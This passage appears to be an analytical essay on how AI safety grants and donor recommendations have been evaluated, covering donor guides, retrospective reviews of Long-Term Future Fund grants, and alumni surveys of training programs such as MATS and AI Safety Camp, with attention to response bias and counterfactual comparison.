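In 2024 the case for the AI Futures Project rested on its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and its role-playing exercise about the future of AI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and risked what looked like most of his wealth to keep the right to criticize it. In 2025 Mowshowitz repeated this argument and added that the US vice president had read *AI 2027* and taken it seriously, and that public discussion had improved a lot. He did not discuss whether the vice president then did anything differently. The project was the most successful of the three, but it was comfortably funded by then, so donors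 had less reason to read about it than about the other two.

Mowshowitz's 2025 entry on Lightcone is mostly about the value of what the organization already runs and what it could do with more money. In 2024 Mowshowitz described Lightcone as rebuilding its finances after a lawsuit by FTX, with running costs of about $3 million a year. By 2025 it was Mowshowitz's top pick in any category. Mowshowitz gave the same cost, referred readers to the previous year's fundraising appeal, and suggested that Lightcone could pay off its mortgage and buy neighboring buildings. Mowshowitz did not cite any particular achievement from the year in between as a reason for the pick. Mowshowitz also disclosed a conflict of interest, a seat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, formerly Lightcone's parent organization.

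Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* on 1 December that there had been no time to renew the guide for 2026, and offered a shorter update focused on Lightcone Commons and some top picks. The post includes a fundraising letter from Balsa, in which Jennifer Chen writes that the organization usually raises about $100,000 a year but received $280,000 in 2025, which allowed it to hire a full-time policy analyst. Balsa also studied the movements of all 93 ships that qualify under the Jones Act, and repeated the study in 2026, when the government had suspended the law for petroleum products.

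Chen was asking for $650,000, so this is not an independent review. Readers can still compare the work with the money, which they can't do with the 2025 entry on the AI Futures Project because it gives no budget.

*The commons without the tragedy*, the home page of the new funding platform Lightcone Commons, now links to a report on the platform's first round of grants. If evaluators put their effort into the platform and do not publish their assessments, donors who have not joined will have less information than they had in 2025.

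### Dickens's reviews of policy organizations

Michael Dickens, another individual donor, began reviewing AI policy organizations in November 2024. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) argued that technical research would probably not solve the problem in time and that policy work looked more promising. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), Dickens admitted to being unqualified to evaluate such organizations but had found nobody else trustworthy enough to rely on. Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it is safe, and supports trying for one despite not expecting it to happen, because every other plan looks worse.

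Dickens looks back more explicitly than Mowshowitz. Dickens's main recipient in 2024 was PauseAI US, which organizes protests for a halt to advanced AI development. A year later the protests had produced no big visible effect. Dickens had expected this but still counted it as weak evidence against the protests. Research on other movements provided evidence in favor of protests, but the best studies concerned nationwide protests, and Dickens found no good evidence on small ones.

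PauseAI US also ran letter-writing campaigns, including one in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation. Dickens had not considered these campaigns the year before, but now thought they might be the group's most important work. As with the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Manifold Markets, the funder remained confident in the recipient, but for different reasons. Dickens planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000.

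MIRI published a widely read book in 2025, and Dickens put the success of its launch at about the 75th percentile of what Dickens would have predicted a year earlier. This is a useful way to state a result, although it would be more convincing if Dickens had written the prediction down beforehand. Dickens also gave MIRI credit for having been a favorite since 2015, reasoning that a preference that has lasted ten years will probably continue. MIRI's work changed greatly in those years. Larks had supported it for its mathematics, whereas in 2025 Dickens preferred its approach to policy research to any other organization's, because MIRI starts from what would have to happen to prevent extinction.

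An organization that fails can drop out of these reviews without comment. Dickens had praised the Center for AI Policy for its focus on extinction and its concrete plan, and encouraged others to fund it, though Dickens's own limited budget went elsewhere. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that the center has since shut down, and cites an argument that donors give too little to this kind of advocacy. Dickens's 2025 review discusses only the leading candidates for a donation and does not mention the center, so readers cannot tell from it whether the closure changed Dickens's view of the recommendation.

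Dickens and Mowshowitz agree about some organizations, and both think highly of Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous abilities of AI systems to policymakers. They disagree about where the next dollar should go. Mowshowitz would give it to Lightcone and also values unconventional technical research. Dickens prefers PauseAI US, partly because no grantmaker supports it. Mowshowitz also likes projects that large funders overlook, but thinks donors behave badly if they always wait until an organization has no other source of funding. Mowshowitz was confident in Miles's videos, while Dickens left video projects aside because he had no good way to evaluate them.

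Better records of past results would settle only part of this, since Dickens could learn that Lightcone had an excellent year and still prefer a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

### What replaced output per dollar

The table compares what each reviewer recorded.

| | What they review | Results | Money | Policy and advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Organizations | Most of the year's papers | Spending and, from 2018, reserves | Some, with little credit |
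| Arb Research, 2023–2025 | Research agendas | Papers and posts | Funders' names, with some budgets in 2023 | Left out |
| Mowshowitz, 2024–2025 | Organizations | Selected achievements | How much more an organization could use | Included |
| Dickens, 2024–2025 | Organizations | Selected achievements and changes of opinion | Mostly offers to match donations | Main subject |

Donors now have far more to read about policy and advocacy. But like Larks, Mowshowitz and Dickens cannot measure the effects of this work, so they rely heavily on their opinion of the people involved. In 2024 Mowshowitz looked for people who had already shown that they could build connections and cause "real movement". Dickens looks for groups that say loudly and credibly that preventing extinction is their priority. Such statements are evidence that a group has the right aims, but it may still achieve nothing.

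Donors have lost an easy way to notice when an organization becomes less productive. Larks's figures showed MIRI's spending rising while its published work shrank. There may have been good reasons for this, but donors could see that they should ask about it. A list of recent achievements and an estimate of how much more the organization could spend would not have shown them this change.

Someone could restore part of the comparison for technical research by sorting Arb Research's links by employer and adding budgets from American nonprofits' public tax returns. This would be tedious and, like Larks's reviews, would miss private work. It would also be of little use for PauseAI US or the AI Futures Project, whose main results so far are letters to Congress and a scenario that the vice president read.

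## Checking what individual grants produced

Donor guides rarely cover small grants to individuals. Someone who wants to know what a $30,000 grant to one researcher achieved has to look up that researcher. The few people who have done this for AI safety mostly examined grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose public records include the names of most grantees and sometimes the reasons for funding them.

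### Sempere's search for 28 grantees

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already reviewed these rounds.

Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could find out alone. Sempere set aside five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, having heard things about those projects from people who did not expect an evaluation. The table gives the verdicts on the other 23 grants, with averages calculated from the totals.

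| Verdict | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

A commenter asked whose expectations these were. Sempere answered that he had judged each grant separately, by whether it achieved the purpose given in the write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The verdicts therefore have no common scale, and a modest project that did better than expected may have achieved less than an ambitious one that disappointed.

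The grants with very little information were the largest on average, and the biggest grant of the two rounds, $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, has no verdict. Habryka had expressed many doubts about that grant. The grants that did as well as expected total less than $150,000, as do those in each of the two unsuccessful groups. The six that did better than expected include $39,000 for Robert Miles, which leaves only $139,500 for the other five. The center's grant is therefore too large to be in any of these groups, so Sempere must either have found very little about it or have set it aside.

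### How many of the grants succeeded

Sempere at first assumed that projects with no trace online had failed, but after following up on some grants, concluded that some grantees had done work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. The six grants with very little information could therefore be successes, failures or a mixture. The next table counts the top two verdicts as successes and shows how much the success rate depends on these six grants.

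| Treatment of grants without a verdict | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All six unknowns failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave out the six unknowns | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All six unknowns succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |
| The six unknowns and the five set aside all failed | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |

Seventeen grants are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of the grants these managers might have made, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 41% to 83%.

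The grants with a verdict were not a random sample, however. Grantees who publish are easier for an outsider to judge and probably more likely to have succeeded, so 65% may be too high. The interval also doesn't account for mistaken verdicts. If two of the eleven successes were actually disappointments, the success rate among these grants would fall to 53%.

Sempere summed up the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate". The post does not show the calculation, but the figure fits the last row of the table, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money. If that is where it came from, it counts eleven grants as failures even though Sempere never judged them. In that case, quoting it as the share of grants that worked would make the fund look worse than the evidence does.

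People disagreed about whether the outcome was good. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another left out the unknowns and noted that about as many grants did better than expected (six) as did as expected (five) or worse (six), which suggested that the managers had judged the odds well. But the managers had made few explicit predictions, so Sempere had to infer their expectations from write-ups that were sometimes opaque.

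None of these readings can settle how well a hits-based fund did, because the verdicts don't measure how much each success was worth. A commenter wanted another category for grants that did vastly better than expected, and suggested that the note-taking company Roam might belong in it. Sempere agreed that ignoring total value was one of the post's weaknesses.

The most useful finding may be that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better than others. Gooen, who had suggested the project and read the private verdicts, had the same impression. A fund could wait for applicants to prove themselves first, but it would then mostly reach people who could afford to work unpaid. Sempere also recognized that this approach had tradeoffs.

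Sempere described a few more patterns in reply to questions. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned. Most of the researchers had produced something, and those who had produced nothing seemed to have had vaguer plans, though Sempere admitted that a plan might look vaguer after it failed. Individuals did better than organizations, but there were few organizations in the comparison.

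Only one of the 28 grants was for upskilling, so the review is a poor guide to the many upskilling grants the fund made later. The 28 are also about 3% of the grants the fund eventually made, and commenters pointed out that the fund had already changed a good deal by 2021.

### The two verdicts that Sempere published

Sempere published detailed verdicts on only two grants. One was $39,000 for Miles to make videos. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, and judged the grant more successful than expected.

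That calculation attributes all the views to the fund's money, although Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on the membership site Patreon, and probably some advertising revenue. Sempere allowed for this by suggesting that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. However, Caleb Parikh noted in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies* that some of the fund's money for "Rob", apparently Miles, had supported other field-building projects. Dividing all of the money by the views would therefore overstate the videos' cost.

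The increase in views doesn't show what the grant changed, because the channel might have grown without it. Sempere also thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which was hard to measure. On the EA Forum three years later, one commenter said they knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. This is closer to what donors want to know than view counts are, but the commenter didn't say how many people.

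The other published verdict concerns $50,000 for Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran Kocherga, a center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its website is in Russian, so Sempere wrote to Matyuhin and relied on his answer. Matyuhin said the grant kept the center open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. The center had since moved online and held 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant as successful as expected, although the case for the center's impact had hardly changed in three years. Here "successful" mostly means that the center survived. Matyuhin did at least say what would have happened without the grant, which Sempere could not have learned from a web search.

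### Why the other verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote up the remaining grants in a private document and shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere expected some grantees to find a public verdict unfair or stressful. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and other people might treat them worse after reading a negative review. Most of these grantees had probably taken a reasonable risk that did not work out. Sempere's verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee a lot of harm.

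These are good reasons to be careful with a review that relied on a short web search, but the caution means that nobody outside a small group can check whether Sempere rated grants harshly or leniently, or correct a rating that is wrong. Donors also can't use the totals to see which manager's choices did best, although the original payout reports were signed.

Asking grantees for permission would have solved part of the problem. One 2019 grantee offered in the comments to have their verdict published. But grantees who had done well would presumably agree more often than the others, so publishing only the verdicts of those who agreed would make the fund look better than it was. Publishing results by type of grant would protect individuals and still inform donors, though with 23 grants some groups would contain only one or two people.

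### The $100,000 video game

Three years later, Nicolae (2024) avoided some of these difficulties in *Review of Past Grants* by choosing a grant to a company. Nicolae looked through EA Funds' public database and chose a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had approved for Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The company was to develop and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that neither prevents people from switching it off nor manipulates them into doing so.

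After almost two years, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside the database. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called *NewCity*, in 2020, but abandoned it in 2023 and published the source code. Nicolae also doubted that a finished game would have achieved much, since Miles had explained the same problem in two videos in 2017. Nicolae argued that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for cataract surgery for about 4,000 people.

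The comparison with health charities is a reason for donors to give elsewhere, but the fund's managers could not have acted on it, because donors had given them the money to improve the long-term future. The managers could only have saved the money or spent it on a better project with that aim.

The manager who had led the evaluation, and who also worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that the fund probably would not make it again. The creator did not seem to have done much with the money, though something might still appear. But the manager considered this the usual outcome for a new venture, since most software startups produce little, and said $100,000 would pay a competent engineer a market salary for only two to five months. The manager also rejected the idea that donors should expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's, and told anyone who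 wanted it, "Do not give to the LTFF."

Another commenter thought this defense addressed the wrong kind of failure. Funders should accept that some finished games will have no effect, because nobody can predict whether a game will become popular. But when a grant pays for making a game, the game should be much more likely to get finished than to become popular. That standard seems right to me for established studios, but Lone Pine Games had released only one title, and small developers often abandon games.

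The manager's other defense was that the grant came at the peak of the funding boom, when donors connected with FTX had made money abundant and good projects were hard to find. This explains the fund's low standard, but it is a weaker reason for spending the money at once, because a fund short of good projects can wait for better ones. The managers could not have known that FTX would collapse four months later, but after it did, they turned away applicants whom $100,000 would have supported.

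The boom may also explain why the fund paid so little attention to how the money was spent. A commenter asked what follow-up there had been, and one of the managers gave these details, as quoted under *Review of Past Grants*:

- **Progress reports.** Grantees send one every six months.
- **Staged payments.** There were none for this grant. For a similar one, the fund would now try to tie payments to concrete results, though agreeing on these could double the time an evaluation takes.
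- **Repayment.** The fund's agreements often allow it to reclaim money after unsatisfactory progress. The manager was reluctant to do so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand, and believed that the grantee had put in the promised hours.

If the company reported on schedule, the fund would have received about three reports by the time Nicolae searched the web, so its managers probably knew much more than the public about how the project had gone.

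Even a finished game would have been hard to judge. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of the fund's managers thought the game was excellent and conveyed the ideas faithfully, but didn't know of anyone it had persuaded to work on AI safety. Someone else replied that several people had told them about discovering AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. They could disagree this much because neither had survey results.

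Nicolae reported finding "numerous other cases, many even worse", including digital creators who had made barely any content and researchers who had published no papers, but did not list them. One grant chosen because it had a poor result cannot show how often the fund's grants failed. Parikh's team had the reports it could have used to test the claim, and a manager offered to compare them with Nicolae's list if one existed.

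### What a proper evaluation would cost

The discussion of the game turned to why nobody had evaluated the fund systematically. One participant wrote in 2022 that EA Funds had made hundreds of grants and never published an assessment of the results. This person hadn't known about Sempere's review and, after being told of it, still thought that reviewing two dozen grants from one fund was very little.

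Money was one obstacle. One commenter thought it reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation, but doubted that donors would like this. Another proposed spending 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 for three years of grants, which the commenter thought would pay a very competent person for four to six months.

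The Long-Term Future Fund gave away almost $35 million in all, so 2% would have been about $700,000, or roughly $850 per grant. At the commenter's rate of pay, that would pay for around 11 hours on each grant. An evaluator could interview the grantee, read some of the work and ask a specialist about it, and would often have spent longer on the grant than the manager who approved it. The fund would have made about 16 fewer grants of average size. Evaluating a random sample of 100 grants would have cost far less and still given a much better estimate than Sempere's.

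Participants also suggested cheaper methods. The fund could send grantees a form that quoted their original plans, ask how well they had achieved them, and audit some of the answers at random. In 2021 the head of EA Funds had suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that scored more than 120 points in votes on the EA Forum, whatever its conclusions. The fund could then not refuse to pay for a review because it was critical, but people vote for posts they enjoy reading, and a careful review of 100 obscure grants might not get enough votes.

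### The fund's own checks

The fund did check some of its own results. Probably in autumn 2025, Parikh described looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants. At least 14 were doing work that Parikh considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or other catastrophic risks. Parikh could not quickly tell what the other four were doing. The whole check took less than 20 minutes.

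Fourteen of 18 is 78%, and the true figure could be as high as 100%, depending on the other four. This is encouraging, but Parikh led the fund that made the grants and did not say how the 18 were chosen. The check also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have found such jobs without a grant.

Parikh was responding to a worry about "bycatch", people the movement attracts but finds no useful place for, and took the result as moderate evidence that this was uncommon among grantees. Parikh did not expect the check to change other people's minds much. Someone replied that grantees are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so they are the least likely to become bycatch. Following up with rejected applicants, particularly those the fund narrowly turned down, would help to answer this.

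The fund had also promised a more thorough review. In 2023 a reader asked what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A fund representative answered that the fund had nothing public yet but was conducting retrospective evaluations, which would look at upskilling grants in particular. Informal internal checks suggested that these grants often helped people move into useful work quickly. The fund hoped to share data within a few months, and wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluation to reduce bias.

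In the 2024 discussion of the video game, a manager reported that the fund had commissioned some work of this kind but was "unhappy with the results". The manager thought better evaluations should be a priority for the next six months and listed the areas to cover, from technical research to community building. None of these evaluations seems to have been published by early December 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh's announcement of the closure, does not mention any.

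"Unhappy with the results" could mean that the evaluators did poor work or that they reached unwelcome conclusions. The manager's wish for better methods suggests the former, and nothing indicates that the fund was hiding a bad record. But a funder that sees an evaluation before deciding whether to publish it creates a selection effect, even if it acts in good faith, because people look harder for flaws in findings they dislike. The fund could have avoided this by promising beforehand to publish whatever the evaluators found.

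When the fund closed, EA Funds called it "highly impactful" and said that one advantage of a fund over an individual donor is that it can track outcomes. The managers had seen more outcomes than any donor could, but donors have had to rely on the managers' account of what those outcomes were.

### Asking the grantees

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, took a more open approach with ACX Grants, which funds AI safety projects among many others. He asked grantees for updates one to three years after their grants and published the responses project by project. The updates on AI safety projects include work that a web search would miss. Sempere had this kind of information about Matyuhin's center but lacked it for most of the other grantees he reviewed.

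Grantees can reliably say whether they finished a paper or started an organization, but they are not neutral judges of how good it was.

A grantee's silence is also hard to interpret. One grantee did not respond about a project outside AI safety, at an organization that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. A commenter explained that the grantee no longer actively worked there, and that the project was mostly finished and had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

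## Surveys of people who went through funded training programs

Careers have become the most measured result of AI safety grants, partly because many of the grants pay for training and partly because people who never answer a funder's email may still list a new employer on LinkedIn. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, puts spending on training programs for the field at $70 million or more. A program can learn within a year or two how many of its graduates have AI safety jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund's quick check of 18 grantees used much the same measure.

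Most of the published figures are high. They say much less about how many graduates would have found such jobs without the program.

### Three surveys by MATS

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on making AI more capable. Since joining the program, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

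MATS also lets some participants continue their research for four more months. It accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for the spring 2024 extension, and reached 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and four more did some related work. The other three had no paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of its process for helping people move on from the program. Most participants had hoped to join one of the companies building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

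According to MATS, around 75% of the extension's participants published their research as a paper, blog post or code. The review is inconsistent about how many passed peer review. In one place, it reports that conferences accepted 57% of the published work, which would mean that about 43% of participants had an accepted paper. In another, it gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort.

A third of the 18 were independent researchers, who usually live on grants. To join the extension, participants also had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. The participants' success therefore partly reflects funders' decisions, as the survival of organizations does.

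The survey from late 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS analyzed 106 of them and gave no response rate, but most alumni can't have answered, since MATS counted 446 fellows in its recruitment post for summer 2026. The job figures are hard to believe. Across all cohorts, they place about 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and about 86 at companies building the most advanced AI, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. A few could be, for example on a safety team at Anthropic. But all 18 respondents in the newest cohort are listed as working at such companies, only a year after MATS found it very hard to place anyone there. The written summary doesn't match the survey's tables either, because it plays down research skills, the benefit of the program that respondents named most often. Donors can't rely on these job figures until MATS explains what the categories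 mean.

### The 2022 alignment course

The organizers of a 2022 introductory course on AI alignment received 450 applications and offered 342 places. From the application forms, they judged that 18 of the 342 people were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up everyone online as well as sending out a survey, so their results depended less on who chose to answer. They found 123 people (36%) working on AI safety about full-time, an increase of 105.

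The organizers used the career plans in the application forms to decide whom the course had influenced. Twenty of the 105 had planned a different career or had no plans. The organizers believed most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety, so the organizers claimed only to have helped them enter the field sooner and do better work.

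This claim is more modest than the headline figure. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people but £7,500 for each of the 20.

The 20 could still be too many, because AI became a much bigger subject between 2022 and 2024, and people curious enough to apply for an alignment course might have found another way in. It could also be too few, because some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that organizers can never know which steps people took because of a course, since participants sign up because the subject already interests them. The organizers could have learned something by looking up the 108 applicants who got no offer, but they reported nothing about those applicants.

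### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people in small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks or months. Its organizers list dozens of jobs and internships that participants later got, and they commissioned an outside assessment. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

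Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and had at least one publication afterward, not counting the camp project. Removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction.

They also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 answers. Four respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Those four are 17% of respondents but only 1.6% of all 249 participants, which would be the right figure if the camp had been pivotal for no one else. Holton estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

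A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on how it is run, so Arb Research estimated a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. Combining the extreme assumptions widens the range to $6,000–60,000. Using the survey's 1.6% instead, the cost would be about $38,000–190,000 per new researcher.

The assessment discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp. One of them, co-founder Gavin Leech, was among the handful of respondents who called it pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Because so few people gave that answer, his response makes a real difference to the total. Holton, who did the investigation, had expected virtually everyone to be already on the way into the field and was surprised by several clear exceptions.

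Thomas-Walters checked what 17 training programs had published about their results and found that only AI Safety Camp had paid for an outside assessment and released all of it. Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, replied that the camp did so because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

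### Why the figures run high

People with good news are more likely to answer a survey. To show how much this could matter, the table gives the lowest possible figure, counting none of the people who didn't answer as working on AI safety, and the highest, counting all of them.

| | Whole group | People with data | Share of these working on AI safety | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
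| MATS, first four programs | about 157 | 72 | 78% | 36–90% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 | 18 | 61% full-time | 31–81% |
| AI Safety Camp, all camps | 249 | 24 | 71%, including side projects | 7–97% |
| 2022 alignment course | 342 | 342 | 36% about full-time | 36%, if the search missed nobody |

The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of the range. But only the course has a figure that doesn't depend on guesses about people who didn't respond, and that figure is the lowest of the four.

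Programs also choose people who were already likely to succeed, and looking everyone up doesn't correct for that. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most significant finding in the MATS report, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid would probably have found another way into the field. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned doing alignment research on their own without a mentor.

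The programs also ask participants to judge the program's influence. In the 2024 survey, 78% told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, so readers can't tell how many people chose the stronger one. Like grantees, alumni have some reason to give a flattering answer.

Several programs can also take credit for the same person. One respondent told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp's organizers list two founders of Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, among their alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, but a funder who adds up their results will count Apollo twice. Such overlap is common, as 139 of 647 alumni across nine research fellowships had done at least one other fellowship.

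### What MATS's application data show

In May 2026, MATS (2026) used data from five cohorts to test how accurately applications predict success. If they predicted it very accurately, comparing admitted and rejected applicants would be of little use, because the two groups would differ too much. About 2,200 people had applied for the latest cohort, and MATS made around 120 offers.

Applicants had taken a standard coding test. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But among accepted applicants, scores had almost no relationship to the ratings that mentors later gave them. In its analysis, MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. That recommendation slightly overstates the evidence, because only accepted applicants received ratings and most of them had done well on the test. With so few low scorers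 in the group, the relationship could look weak even if the test were a good predictor across all applicants.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the test with education, experience and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because MATS fitted its formula to the same 55 to 67 people whose ratings it was predicting. It used up to nine pieces of information about each person, and nine random numbers would explain around 15% of the variation by chance.

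Later publications were somewhat more predictable. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, its formula identified the one who had 72–78% of the time. This was again measured on the same people used to fit the formula. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the best predictor.

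It isn't clear which of these outcomes a program should try to predict. MATS also has reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these scores and mentors' ratings in three cohorts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The plan scores were even less related to later publications.

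MATS did not follow the careers of the people it turned down. Its closest work was *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which found that 26% of the latest applicants had applied before. Of these, 15% were wanted by at least one group of mentors, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. MATS doesn't know when the returning applicants last applied or how far they got. But there were almost five of them for every offer, so many people evidently keep trying to enter the field after a rejection.

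### How a 60% placement rate can shrink

Suppose a program admits 100 people at a cost of $30,000 each, and 60 of them are working on AI safety eighteen months later. Its placement rate is 60%, at $50,000 per placement. If 50 of 100 equally promising rejected applicants are also working in the field, the program has added only about ten people, at $300,000 each.

The next table keeps the 60% placement rate and changes only the result for similar rejected applicants.

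| Similar rejected applicants who enter the field | People the program added, per 100 admitted | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | $60,000 |
| 30% | 30 | $100,000 |
| 50% | 10 | $300,000 |
| 60% | 0 | no one added |

An advertised placement rate is consistent with every row of the table. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published the number in the first column or a figure for any other comparison group, and only two had reported a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

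Kidd objected, fairly, that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have entered the field. If the program in the example got the other 50 people into their jobs six months sooner, it gained 25 years of work, which is valuable and might be very valuable if dangerous AI is only a few years away. But a 60% placement rate doesn't measure that speedup. Programs could test for it by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job.

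Even the ten added people may overstate the program's effect. If five of them took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field has gained only five researchers. Thomas-Walters cites a review that estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026 and found the field short mainly of senior mentors and experienced managers. To learn how many hires displaced equally good candidates, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. Some commenters pointed out that a program may also save employers time by identifying good candidates, which a count of added researchers leaves out.

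### Applicants just below the line

Rejected applicants as a group are a poor comparison because many were much weaker than those who got in. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing only applicants close to the admission cutoff. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are almost equally promising, so if 50% of those who scored 69 and 60% of those who scored 71 end up in AI safety, the program is the most likely explanation for the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

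The weak predictions in the MATS data support the idea that small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites another case that supports it, in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and rated them again later. The typical rating moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who turned out best had started "below average".

Researchers in other fields have used this kind of comparison to study early-career grants and startup programs. The European University Institute compared its postdoctoral fellows with similar applicants who did not become fellows, partly by searching for them on Google. No AI safety program seems to have published such a study. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, released an impact assessment the day before replying to the audit, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

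In 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 people and put about 63 on a waiting list. Those on the waiting list are an obvious comparison group, provided that MATS keeps track of anyone it admitted later. But a single cohort is too small, because a difference of ten percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real difference that large would take nearly 400 people in each group, so several programs would have to combine their data, or MATS would have to combine several years.

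Rejection can also change what applicants do next. Some join a different fellowship, which makes the first one look less useful than it was. Others get discouraged, and *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program rejected them. If rejection drives people away, admitted applicants will look better by comparison even if the training taught them nothing.

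The comparison also covers only borderline applicants. Someone who had worked with ML4Good said its courses are run mostly for the three or so best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that nobody comparable to them gets rejected. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true, and a study of borderline applicants would be more useful for deciding whether to pay for ten more places than for deciding whether the program should exist.

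One commenter wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants for one round, which would give much stronger evidence. Kidd opposed this because mentors volunteer their time and pick their own fellows, the important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd thought there were too few years left before very powerful AI to risk a weaker cohort. Thomas-Walters pointed out that MATS could still look up people it has already rejected. This would require their consent or a documented legal basis for using their applications. The program should also publish its definition of success before anyone sees the data, so that it can't pick a flattering one afterward.

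## Outside evaluations of the funds and scored forecasts of grant results

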